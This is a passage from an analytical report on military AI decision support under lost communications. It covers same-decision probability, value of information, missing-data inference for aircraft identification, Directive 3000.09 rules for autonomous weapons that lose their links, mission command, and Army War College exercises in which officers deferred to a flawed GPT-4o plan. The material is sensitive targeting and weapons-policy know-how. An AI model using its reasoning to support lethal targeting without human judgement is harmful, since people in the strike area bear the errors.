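The same-decision probability counts all reversals equally, whether they would prevent a disaster or a minor mistake. The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from seeing a piece of data before deciding, so it takes the consequences into account.

Suppose that firing on a friendly aircraft causes a loss of 7 units and failing to fire on a hostile one causes a loss of 3. If p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, the expected loss is 7 × (1 − p) for firing and 3 × p for holding fire. Firing has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.70, so the model uses 0.70 as its threshold.

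- If the unit fires now, the expected loss is 0.20 × 7 = 1.40.
- If it waits for the report, it will wrongly hold fire on 4 aircraft in 100 and wrongly fire on 2. The expected loss is 0.04 × 3 + 0.02 × 7 = 0.26.

The report is therefore worth 1.14, not counting any loss from delay. The radar report is worth nothing for this decision because the unit would fire whatever the radar showed.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) describe a civilian case of the same problem in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*. Switzerland had to choose among three sites for storing nuclear waste, and uncertain facts about erosion affected the estimated risk at each. A fact could have a large effect on the estimated risk without making another site the best choice, so further research on it would have been of little value to the decision. They also point out that the value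 of perfect information is an upper limit, because a report that might be wrong is worth less.

Chen and colleagues show why a commander may want both measures. In two invented investment problems, seeing two missing facts raises the expected profit by the same amount, from $500,000 to $1.18 million. The facts have a 40% chance of changing the decision in one problem and only a 1% chance in the other, where the profit is huge if they do. The military equivalent of the 1% case is a report that would almost certainly confirm the decision to strike but might reveal a hospital. That report could be well worth waiting for even though its same-decision probability is 99%.

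Waiting also gives a hostile aircraft time to attack. Let d be the chance that a hostile aircraft attacks before the report arrives, again at a loss of 3. Waiting then adds 0.76 × 3 × d to the expected loss, because 76 of the 100 aircraft are hostile ones that the unit would have fired on after the delay. This added loss reaches 1.14 when d is 50%, so waiting is worthwhile if d is lower than that. If the link has only a 40% chance of delivering the report in time, the break-even point falls to about 19%. A commander only needs to judge whether d is above or below the break-even point, not estimate it precisely.

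When a system requires a fixed number of sources to agree before it makes a decision, losing one source can cause a surprisingly long delay. *Decision Age* (2026) examined a command-and-control rule that required five of six sources. Losing the camera raised the average "decision age", a measure of how stale a decision is, to 7.1 seconds, and 62% of decisions exceeded the limit. Losing the automatic identification system (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, raised the average to 5.2 seconds, and 31% exceeded the limit. The camera had determined the timing of 2.1% of decisions when all sources worked, but it was fast, and without it the rule had to wait for all five remaining sources, including the slowest. If the rule had required all six sources, losing any one of them would have prevented it from reaching a decision.

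### When silence is evidence

These calculations assume that the link is equally likely to lose a report on a hostile aircraft and one on a friendly aircraft. It might instead lose 90% of reports on friendly aircraft and 30% of those on hostile ones, for example if the jamming covers the route that friendly aircraft use to return to base. Of the 100 aircraft, 24 hostile and 18 friendly ones would then have no report, so the probability that an aircraft without a report is hostile would be 24 ÷ 42, or 0.57. The absence of a report would be enough to change the advice from firing to holding fire.

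If the two loss rates were reversed, receiving no report would raise the probability to 0.92. In both cases, receiving no report is different from receiving a report that the aircraft did not reply, which would raise the probability from 0.80 to 0.97.

If the missing report arrived, there is a 59% chance that it would show no reply, which would take the probability to 0.93 and change the advice from holding fire back to firing. The same-decision probability is therefore only 0.41. A value this low is a reason to look for the report, but it doesn't justify firing without it. On the data available now, holding fire is still the better choice, with an expected loss of 1.71 compared with 3.00 for firing.

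*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a model predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury are less able to answer when asked about this, so a missing answer is itself evidence of an injury. In the paper's simulations of five patterns of missing data, the methods that used the fact that data was missing, rather than ignoring it, came close to the best possible accuracy in all five.

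The advantage depends on the pattern of loss staying the same after training. Catoire and colleagues call a change in the pattern "missingness shift" and warn that it can cancel the benefit. A military model that learns in peacetime to draw inferences from missing reports is likely to face this problem in the first days of a war, when jamming replaces faulty radios as the main cause of loss. It may then be safer for the model to draw no inference from a missing report than to interpret it as it did in peacetime.

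Some military software already treats a missing signal as evidence. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes an Airbus system for ships and ground units that extends a NATO standard for identifying targets. One of its inputs is "AIS not received", which has its own set of probabilities for each type of ship.

The probabilities the software should use depend on whether the link works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system normally receives AIS broadcasts from 95% of neutral merchant ships and 20% of enemy warships. A missing broadcast then multiplies the odds that a ship is an enemy by 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. If interference blocks 90% of all broadcasts, the system receives nothing from 90.5% of merchant ships and 98% of warships, and a missing broadcast multiplies the odds by only about 1.08. Software that kept using the normal figures would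 start to label merchant ships as enemies.

The standard allows for different probabilities in different conditions, such as when a radar is jammed. That helps only if somebody knows about the jamming, and at least one unit in the US Army's Ivy Mass exercise mistook partial jamming for an ordinary fault.

### Counting reversals by running the model again

Many models do not give probabilities for data they have not received. A neural network may only rank targets, and a language model may only write a plan. Software can still estimate the same-decision probability by running the model repeatedly.

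One method is to fill the gaps with plausible values:

1. Keep the received data fixed.
2. Draw a value for each missing item from past cases that resemble the present one.
3. Run the model on the completed data and record its recommendation.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the recommendation stays the same.

If 780 of 1,000 runs give the same recommendation, the estimated chance that the missing data would leave it unchanged is 0.78, with a sampling margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Even if 100 runs produced no reversals, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 3%. The software should sample related values jointly, because sampling a ship's speed and type separately might produce unrealistic test cases, such as an oil tanker travelling at 40 knots.

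When the recommendation is a plan, someone also has to define what counts as a change, such as a different target but not different wording. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the staff should first run the model several times without changing anything. If 10% of those runs produce a different target, a reversal rate of 12% with the gaps filled is little evidence that the missing data would change the recommendation.

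Averaging a model's predictions over the possible values of an uncertain input can change many of its decisions. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) averaged chest X-ray predictions over alternative values of a variable that should not have affected the diagnosis. Between 26% and 29% of the labels flipped in several tests on one dataset, and about 15% flipped in two tests on another. These results come from medical images and cannot be used to estimate military reversal rates, but developers of military models could report reversals separately from accuracy in the same way.

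In another method, replay, the staff takes complete past records, deletes the items that are missing now, reruns the model and counts how often its recommendation changes. The staff doesn't have to assume which values are plausible, because the records contain the real ones. If the staff also knows what each object turned out to be, it can count how often the change made the recommendation worse. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) connects the two methods by linking the same-decision probability to the expected agreement between a classifier with all its inputs and one with fewer.

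An average over all past cases can mislead. Suppose that removing the identification report changed none of 100 recommendations based on strong radar tracks, but 40 of 100 based on weak ones. On average, 80% of recommendations were unchanged, but a commander with a weak track should expect only a 60% chance of no change. An estimate based only on records that resemble the present case is better, even though there will be fewer of them. Li and colleagues used a form of replay when they deleted text in WARBENCH, but they scored the quality of the plans and did not count reversals.

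Replay can show how much a model relies on a report, but not what the report's absence means, because it deletes reports regardless of their content, as dropout training does.

Once the links are back, the staff can learn more about whether the missing data would have changed the recommendation. They can rerun the model on all the data it would have had if the links had worked, then compare the result with the original recommendation. The rerun must use the same version of the model and leave out reports from after the decision, because hindsight would make the original advice look worse than it was. The comparison comes too late for that decision, but it is the best available evidence for the next one because it uses data that a real opponent chose to block.

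The record would take time to build. If the advice changed in 11 of 50 outages, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The record would also be incomplete, because reports stored on a destroyed drone never arrive, so the most harmful outages may leave little data to compare.

### Worst-case bounds

If nobody knows why a report is missing, any probability for its content is partly a guess. *Updating Probabilities* discusses a drug trial in which some patients drop out. The researchers know how many patients dropped out but not what their blood pressures were, and the simplest option is to assume that they resemble the patients who stayed.

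Calculating worst-case bounds avoids this guess. Software fills each gap first with the value most favourable to the recommendation and then with the least favourable. If the recommendation is the same at both extremes and for every value in between, the missing data cannot change it. The radar report passes this test because its two possible results give 0.73 and 0.86, but the query result fails because it gives 0.18 or 0.97.

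Several kinds of software already work this way. The classifier in *Reconnoitering the class distinguishing abilities of the features, to know them better* (2022) gives an answer only if its top class leads the runner-up by more than the missing input could change. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) measured how often software could prove that randomly missing inputs did not affect the prediction.

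*Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data* (2025) gives an example with ten yes-or-no facts about a patient. Hiding one fact at a time left the model's decision unchanged in nine cases. In the tenth, the decision became "unknown" because the true answer lay between 0.32 and 0.53, a range that includes the decision threshold of 0.5. A comparison model gave a wrong decision in at least four of the ten cases, with no sign of a problem.

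These bounds cover what the missing report might contain, but not what its loss might reveal about the aircraft. To account for the loss, the staff can calculate how much the loss rates for friendly and hostile aircraft would have to differ to reverse the advice. The received data give odds of 4 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile, and firing requires odds of at least 7 to 3. The missing report therefore reverses the advice if reports on friendly aircraft are more than 12/7 times (about 1.7 times) as likely to be lost as reports on hostile ones. An intelligence officer who could not estimate either loss rate might still be able to judge whether a ratio that high was plausible.

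*A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Quantifying Confidence in Decisions* (Wadekar and Reiter, 2025) applies this kind of test to lead poisoning in North Carolina. About 110,000 of 400,000 children had a blood test on record, and 25% of those had a lead level above 3. In the paper's example, the government would step in if more than 20% of all the children had a level above 3. If the untested children resembled the tested ones, it should step in.

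The extreme assumptions don't help here, because the overall figure would be about 7% if none of the untested children had a high level and 79% if all of them did. It is more useful to know the tipping point, which is that the decision reverses if fewer than about 18% of the untested children have a high level. Doctors are more likely to test children they suspect of exposure, and national estimates put the share of children above 3 at around 10%. Wadekar and Reiter therefore advised against confidence in the decision to intervene.

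Bounds become less useful as more data goes missing, because each gap widens the range. After a heavy attack, the worst case would reverse almost any recommendation. A commander who saw the warning "missing data could change this advice" on every screen would soon ignore it. It would be better to show the bounds with an estimate of how likely a reversal is.

### How long the calculation takes

Thirty missing yes-or-no items have more than a billion possible combinations. Chen and colleagues shortened the search by working out the most that the remaining items could add or subtract. If even the worst remaining values could not reverse the decision, their program counted the whole group of combinations at once. On a problem with 30 missing items and 1.6 billion combinations, the program took 15.5 seconds, while checking every combination did not finish in 20 minutes.

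They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for the simplest kind of probability network, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program solved more than 70% of artificial networks with 100 variables, 25 of them missing, within two hours. That is fast enough for planning an operation but not for an air-defence crew with a minute to decide. The calculation was faster when the model's probability was far from the threshold, so it tends to be slowest for close decisions, where it is most needed.

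Sampling avoids searching every combination but needs many runs of the model. A thousand runs take ten seconds if each takes a hundredth of a second, but more than five hours if a language model on a vehicle's computer needs 20 seconds for each plan. For such a model, the staff could prepare replay results in advance for the most likely losses, such as a satellite link or a particular drone, and look up the result when one occurs.

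### Wrong models and false replies

The figure of 0.78 is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Patriot's record in 2003 suggests that friendly aircraft may reply less often in combat than specified. If only 60% of them replied, the same-decision probability would rise to 0.84, but only because the missing report would be less informative. The unit would be worse off, because after waiting for the report it would fire on 8 friendly aircraft in every 100 tracks instead of 2.

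The 0.80 may be unreliable if the model learned from few examples. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrained models on resampled data and measured how much their predictions for the same person varied. For people with a true risk between 0.7 and 0.8, a small neural network's predictions spanned about 0.39 after training on 500 examples and 0.12 after training on 5,000. An error of 0.12 would be enough to put the aircraft on the other side of the firing threshold. Running the calculation with several versions of the model would show whether the answer depended on which version the unit had.

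Deception can make the same-decision probability and the value of the report disagree. Suppose half of hostile aircraft, rather than 5%, can imitate a friendly reply. A reply would then lower the probability that the aircraft is hostile only to 0.69, just under the threshold for firing. The same-decision probability falls to 0.42, which suggests that the report is vital, but the report's value drops from 1.14 to 0.06 because, after a reply, firing and holding fire are almost equally good choices. If 60% could imitate a reply, the unit would fire whatever the result, and the same-decision probability would rise to 1. An opponent who knows that a unit will wait for a report can also gain time by blocking the report.

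Software can look for false or faulty sources by checking how often each one conflicts with the others. Krüger tested this in a simulation of air surveillance in *Gradual vs. Binary Conflicts in Bayesian Networks Applied to Sensor Failure Detection*. With a good setting, the best of the methods that used the last 100 identifications caught 90% of failing sources and cleared 88% of working ones. About 5% of sources were failing, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. The method is useful for deciding which sensors to inspect, but too slow and too uncertain to show that a particular reply is genuine.

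### What military systems show the commander

No military system is publicly known to report the chance that missing data would reverse its recommendation. Classified systems may do so.

The NATO identification process comes closest to estimating the chance that the missing data would change the recommendation. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, described a prototype in a German air-defence control centre in 2000. It combined the sources into probabilities, multiplied them by a table of losses for each possible mistake, and recommended the identity with the lowest expected loss. Operators could ask for an explanation. The developers also tested how much errors in the assumed probabilities affected the result and found the effect satisfactory, though they warned that contradictory sources could cause problems.

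Bodenmüller describes later systems that can show operators the probability of each identity and warn them about conflicts between sources. These systems have a table of how often each source gives each result, a starting probability for each type of object and a table of losses. The aircraft example uses the same inputs, so software could calculate both the same-decision probability and the value of a missing report without much new data. Bodenmüller could not publish meaningful test results because doing so would have disclosed restricted information.

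Developers have long known about the gap. *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification* (Krüger and Kratzke, 2009) found that existing measures did not fully meet operators' need to know how far they can rely on an identification, and proposed new ones. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), published by the US Army War College, was still proposing ways to measure whether AI-enabled command systems deserve trust. Pfaff notes that models which analyse enemy actions typically work with incomplete information, which makes their output hard to assess, and that trust then depends almost entirely on how well the output matches human experience.

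According to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, Maven is in use at major US headquarters around the world. It combines so many models and data sources that the same-decision probability for a whole strike recommendation probably can't be calculated exactly. It looks more practical for the developers to replay complete records from past exercises, removing one feed at a time, and publish how often the top-ranked option changed.

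## Rules and command practice for acting when contact is lost

A unit that loses its links cannot ask headquarters for a missing report or for permission to act, so someone must decide beforehand what its weapons may do on their own and when its officers may follow a model's advice. The Pentagon has a written policy for the weapons, but for software that only gives advice, it relies on broad principles and a tradition of letting subordinates act without contact.

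### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank candidates and steer the weapon towards them.

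The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones, to plan for broken links. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon must not select and attack a target that an authorised person had not already chosen. A drone could therefore finish an attack after losing contact, as guided drones do in Ukraine, but could not attack a new target.

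The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version and dropped the sentence. Its nearest rule is more general and requires a weapon to complete its attack within limits of time, area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Without a link, it cannot get that input, so it has to stop.

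However, losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack a chosen group of vehicles within a small area for 20 minutes, and the link fails after three. The drone may continue for the other 17 minutes, in which time civilians could walk 1.4 kilometres and enter the area. The limits on target, area and time protect those civilians only if the commander made them tight enough.

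The definitions partly preserve the old restriction on new targets. A weapon that chose a new target after losing contact would be acting as an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what it is "intended" to do, whereas the 2012 rule set out for engineers what the weapon must not do when the link failed. The difference matters because, according to the legal forum Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

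Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the new text as requiring a review of any weapon that has an autonomous mode, which would cover many of these (Scharre, 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*). He also points out that the limit on area is new, so the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. This limit tightens the rules for weapons that are out of contact.

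Other changes loosened the policy. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision do not need the senior review. The 2012 version required people to be at the same place as such a weapon, and Scharre notes that they could shut it down by hand there. The 2023 version lets them supervise it over a network. The operator must still be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but a remote operator needs a working link to do so, and the directive has no specific rule for the loss of that link.

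Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against some autonomous weapons, objects that testing no longer has to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, only to provide "sufficient confidence". Scharre also calls this a softer requirement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and a war with China or Russia would produce many such cases. Outsiders cannot tell how reviewers treat lost links, because the department does not discuss reviews of individual weapons. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review.

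The policy may already have changed again. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, raising concerns about a rapid revision and asking how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Just Security described the update as still pending in July. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

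Changing the rules will have less effect if projects do not follow them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October GAO report on the department's AI projects, which included target-recognition systems. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

### What the directive leaves open for advice

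The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers software that points out or ranks targets as part of a weapon, but may not cover the same algorithm when it runs on a headquarters computer and sends its ranking to an officer. That depends on the definition of a weapon system, which the directive leaves to a separate military dictionary.

Even for weapons, the directive sets no minimum completeness or maximum age for the data behind a recommendation. It requires "transparent feedback on system status", which a designer could reasonably take to include the state of the links, although a light showing that the software is running could also meet the requirement.

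CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system. That would bring much advisory software under the directive. It would also require defining where the chain starts, since a fuel forecast can affect which aircraft carries out a strike.

The June memorandum requires all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt, including software that only advises, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside a system's intended operating conditions. Missing data would count as one such circumstance, but the memorandum does not specify the level of performance required. The memorandum also ordered the National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies to propose standard test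 methods within 120 days, some of which may be classified.

### Mission command

The Army already has a doctrine, mission command, for officers who lose contact. Pfaff quotes the Army's definition of it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". A commander explains the purpose of an operation as well as the task, so that subordinates can change the method when circumstances change and they can't reach anyone to ask.

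Suppose a battalion has orders to hold a bridge so that a brigade can cross the river that night. The battalion loses contact with headquarters and then finds the bridge destroyed. An officer who knows only the task has nothing left to do, but one who knows its purpose can look for a ford and secure it. A planning model at headquarters would still have the bridge in its data and might keep recommending its defence. A local model given the battalion's latest report and the commander's purpose could suggest securing a ford instead.

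There are good arguments that AI will help officers in this position. Daniels expects decision-support tools to help troops make sense of fragmented information. Pfaff argues that software can take over much of the sorting and matching of reports, leaving people to interpret the result and judge the risk. He cites a CSET finding that, with AI, 20 people in the fire support staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did work that had needed significantly more people during the Iraq War. If the links fail, however, those 20 people may not be able to do the same work by hand.

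Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that uncritical use of AI threatens mission command, which depends on trust between people, a shared understanding of the situation and the willingness to take initiative. They argue that officers who defer to software will lose the habit of judgement, and they worry that technology tempts commanders to centralise decisions. A headquarters that can see every vehicle and generate a plan in seconds has less reason to let a battalion decide for itself, and a battalion used to receiving those plans will be badly prepared when they stop.

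The two sides also disagree about *abductive reasoning*, which means finding a plausible explanation for incomplete or surprising evidence. Wilcox and Metcalf believe that generative AI cannot do it because the models only extend patterns in their training data. Pfaff considers support for it one of AI's main benefits in combat. In his example, software detects that some armoured vehicles are spaced oddly, and soldiers suggest that they may be a feint or may be guarding something valuable. The software then searches for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. Because Pfaff describes people and software working together, he could be right even if the software could not have suggested the feint itself. But the search depends on data links, and if reports of supply vehicles cannot get through, the staff may wrongly conclude that there are none.

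Whether AI that relies on a feed from headquarters strengthens mission command depends largely on what a unit still has when the feed stops. A local model and recent data help, as do officers who have practised deciding without them. A unit that has only received finished recommendations may then be worse off than one that never had the software.

### The Army War College exercises

Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

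In the first exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to develop American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor the model brought it up. The lead facilitator noticed the gap. Wilcox and Metcalf treat the model's omission as a failure of abductive reasoning, but the students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise does not show that people without AI would have done better.

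On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked the model for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about 30 minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change its plan and nearly lost.

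Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and neither exercise had a comparison group to show how often teams without AI also cling to a bad first plan. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so the games are weak evidence of how good a model's plans would be today. The officer's deference is more likely to persist, because people have more reason to trust a model that is usually right.

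The accounts of the two exercises do not mention broken communication links. Jamming appears only in a fictional scene at the start of the article, in which an officer cannot reach the troops who could confirm a threat while the software recommends firing. A repeat of the July game could test the effect of lost contact by cutting off the team's reports on its own supplies halfway through. Without current supply data, the model could easily get the resource limits wrong, and observers could see whether the team noticed.

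### Pfaff's three tests of fit

Pfaff thinks past accuracy is a poor guide to whether a plan deserves trust. A plan can fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed even though the model based it on a coincidence in the data. He therefore proposes judging how well the people, software and data together fit the environment they have to work in.

*Representational fit* is whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand. For the battalion at the river, this fit would be poor if the map showed an intact bridge but not that the last report on it was six hours old. *Inferential fit* is whether the system helps people form and test plausible explanations. If the guards at the bridge go silent, the software should help the staff consider an attack, jamming and a broken radio, and look for evidence to distinguish them. *Adaptive fit* is whether decisions improve over time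 through feedback. The battalion's discovery of a ford should change the next recommendation, and the staff should learn from the outage once contact returns.

The tests are broader than an accuracy score and harder to quantify, but an exercise could measure parts of them. For representational fit, testers could break a link, ask officers where ten friendly units are and how old each position is, and compare the answers with the true positions and report times. An officer who gives an old position but knows its age has understood the picture better than one who believes it is current.

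Pfaff also divides military data into three layers, which helps show what data a unit should carry. Foundational data provides a strategic baseline, and a unit can load it before an operation. Situational data comes from tactical sensors, many of them the unit's own. Contextual data helps a unit understand the wider operation. A cut-off unit probably loses this layer first, because most of it comes from other units and higher headquarters.

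### Proposals for testing, authority and training

The defence analyst Branko Ruzic makes the most direct proposal on missing data in *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Before leaving controlled testing, an AI targeting or identification system would have to pass trials in "communications-denied environments where AI operates with stale or incomplete data". The trials would also cover damaged sensors, deception and the vehicles of many allies. Passing would be a binding condition of purchase. Ruzic wants independent testers to have the power to block a system, because programme managers can now declare the risk acceptable and proceed despite the testers' findings.

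A certificate would be more useful if it listed the test conditions, such as which feeds the testers removed and how old they let the data become. A commander could then see whether the current outage was worse than any they had tested. Daniels similarly recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training.

Prewar tests cannot cover every kind of jamming, so CSET recommends regularly recertifying the units that use decision support. It also advises commanders to set when, where and in what context their staff may use it, and to prepare to change the software's settings as conditions change. To apply this advice to lost links, a commander could issue a short list of rules before an operation. The age limits here are illustrative.

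| Task of the model | Use its advice if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a supply route | Reports on the roads are under six hours old | Send a vehicle ahead to check |
| Rank vehicles for refuelling | Fuel reports are under one hour old | Ask the crews by voice |
| Rank aircraft for a strike | Fuel and position reports are under two minutes old | Confirm with the aircraft's controller |
| Identify an aircraft as hostile | The result of the identification query has arrived | The crew decides under its rules for self-defence |

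Such rules work only if somebody in the unit has the authority to enforce them. Daniels wants the military to clarify who has authority over an AI system at each stage of its life cycle. Ruzic asks for rules on who can switch a system off in the field, and for a manual procedure to replace it. Somebody low enough in the chain of command has to hold the authority to switch the system off, because a battalion that needs the division's permission cannot get it while the link is down.

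Ruzic would also require a tamper-proof log of everything the sensors and the model received, which would make it easier to reconstruct an outage. CSET proposes an officer in each unit who reports AI failures to a higher authority, and this officer could also keep the record of advice given during outages.

Daniels recommends training troops to use AI with earned confidence instead of automatic doubt. Ruzic suggests exercises in which the software gives plausible but flawed advice. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they consult a model, and to see models fail in training before relying on them in operations. The July game supports this advice, and exercises could easily include model failures caused by missing data.

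### The cost in time

Ruzic argues that skipping strict tests is slower than running them, because a few weeks of testing can prevent an accident that would halt use of the system for months. Programme managers may object that the tests take too long when an opponent is fielding new systems quickly, but the Patriot case supports Ruzic's argument. The second shooting in 2003 led to restrictions that effectively removed Patriot from combat.

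Testing saves time overall only if it prevents enough delay from accidents. If testing takes four weeks and an accident would halt use of the system for 26, testing must lower the chance of such an accident by more than about 15 percentage points (4 ÷ 26) to save time on average. This calculation omits deaths from accidents, and preventing those is a better reason to test than saving time. It also omits deaths that might occur because a useful system arrived four weeks late, and in the middle of a war there could be many. The case for requiring strict testing before use is therefore strongest in peacetime, when delay does the least harm.

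Ruzic's reply does not answer the objection to abstention when the delay comes mid-fight. A model that refuses to identify an aircraft until a report arrives may get its own unit killed. The directive accepts some risk for this reason, and its definition of minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A fixed rule against acting on incomplete data would be too strict, because the harm from waiting can outweigh the benefit. Commanders can weigh part of this in advance by deciding which missing reports justify a delay and how long it may last.

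### How people respond to a warning

Ruzic wants displays to show when each sensor last updated, next to the model's confidence. This is sensible and easy to add, but it helps only if it leads people to change their decisions when they should. The War College exercises did not test such a warning, and the published accounts of the Army's jamming trials at Ivy Mass do not report a test of one. Knowing about the jamming prompted soldiers there to investigate it, but a warning on a display could affect a commander's trust in a recommendation differently.

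The July game gives some reason to doubt that a warning label would stop people from deferring to a model. One team member still deferred to the model after the team had found the flaw in its plan by itself, which should be more convincing than a label on a screen. People can also overreact to a warning and stop using good advice along with bad.

An experiment could measure how often staffs accept bad recommendations and reject good ones when data is missing. Testers would give three groups of similar staffs the same 100 recommendations, including 20 bad ones that the missing data would reverse. The first group would see no warning, the second would see "data missing", and the third would see which report was missing and how likely it was to change the advice. If the second group rejected 10 of the 20 bad recommendations and 40 of the 80 good ones, the warning would have made it more cautious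 without helping it tell good advice from bad. The more detailed warning would be worth using if the third group rejected most of the bad recommendations, kept most of the good ones and did not take much longer to decide.
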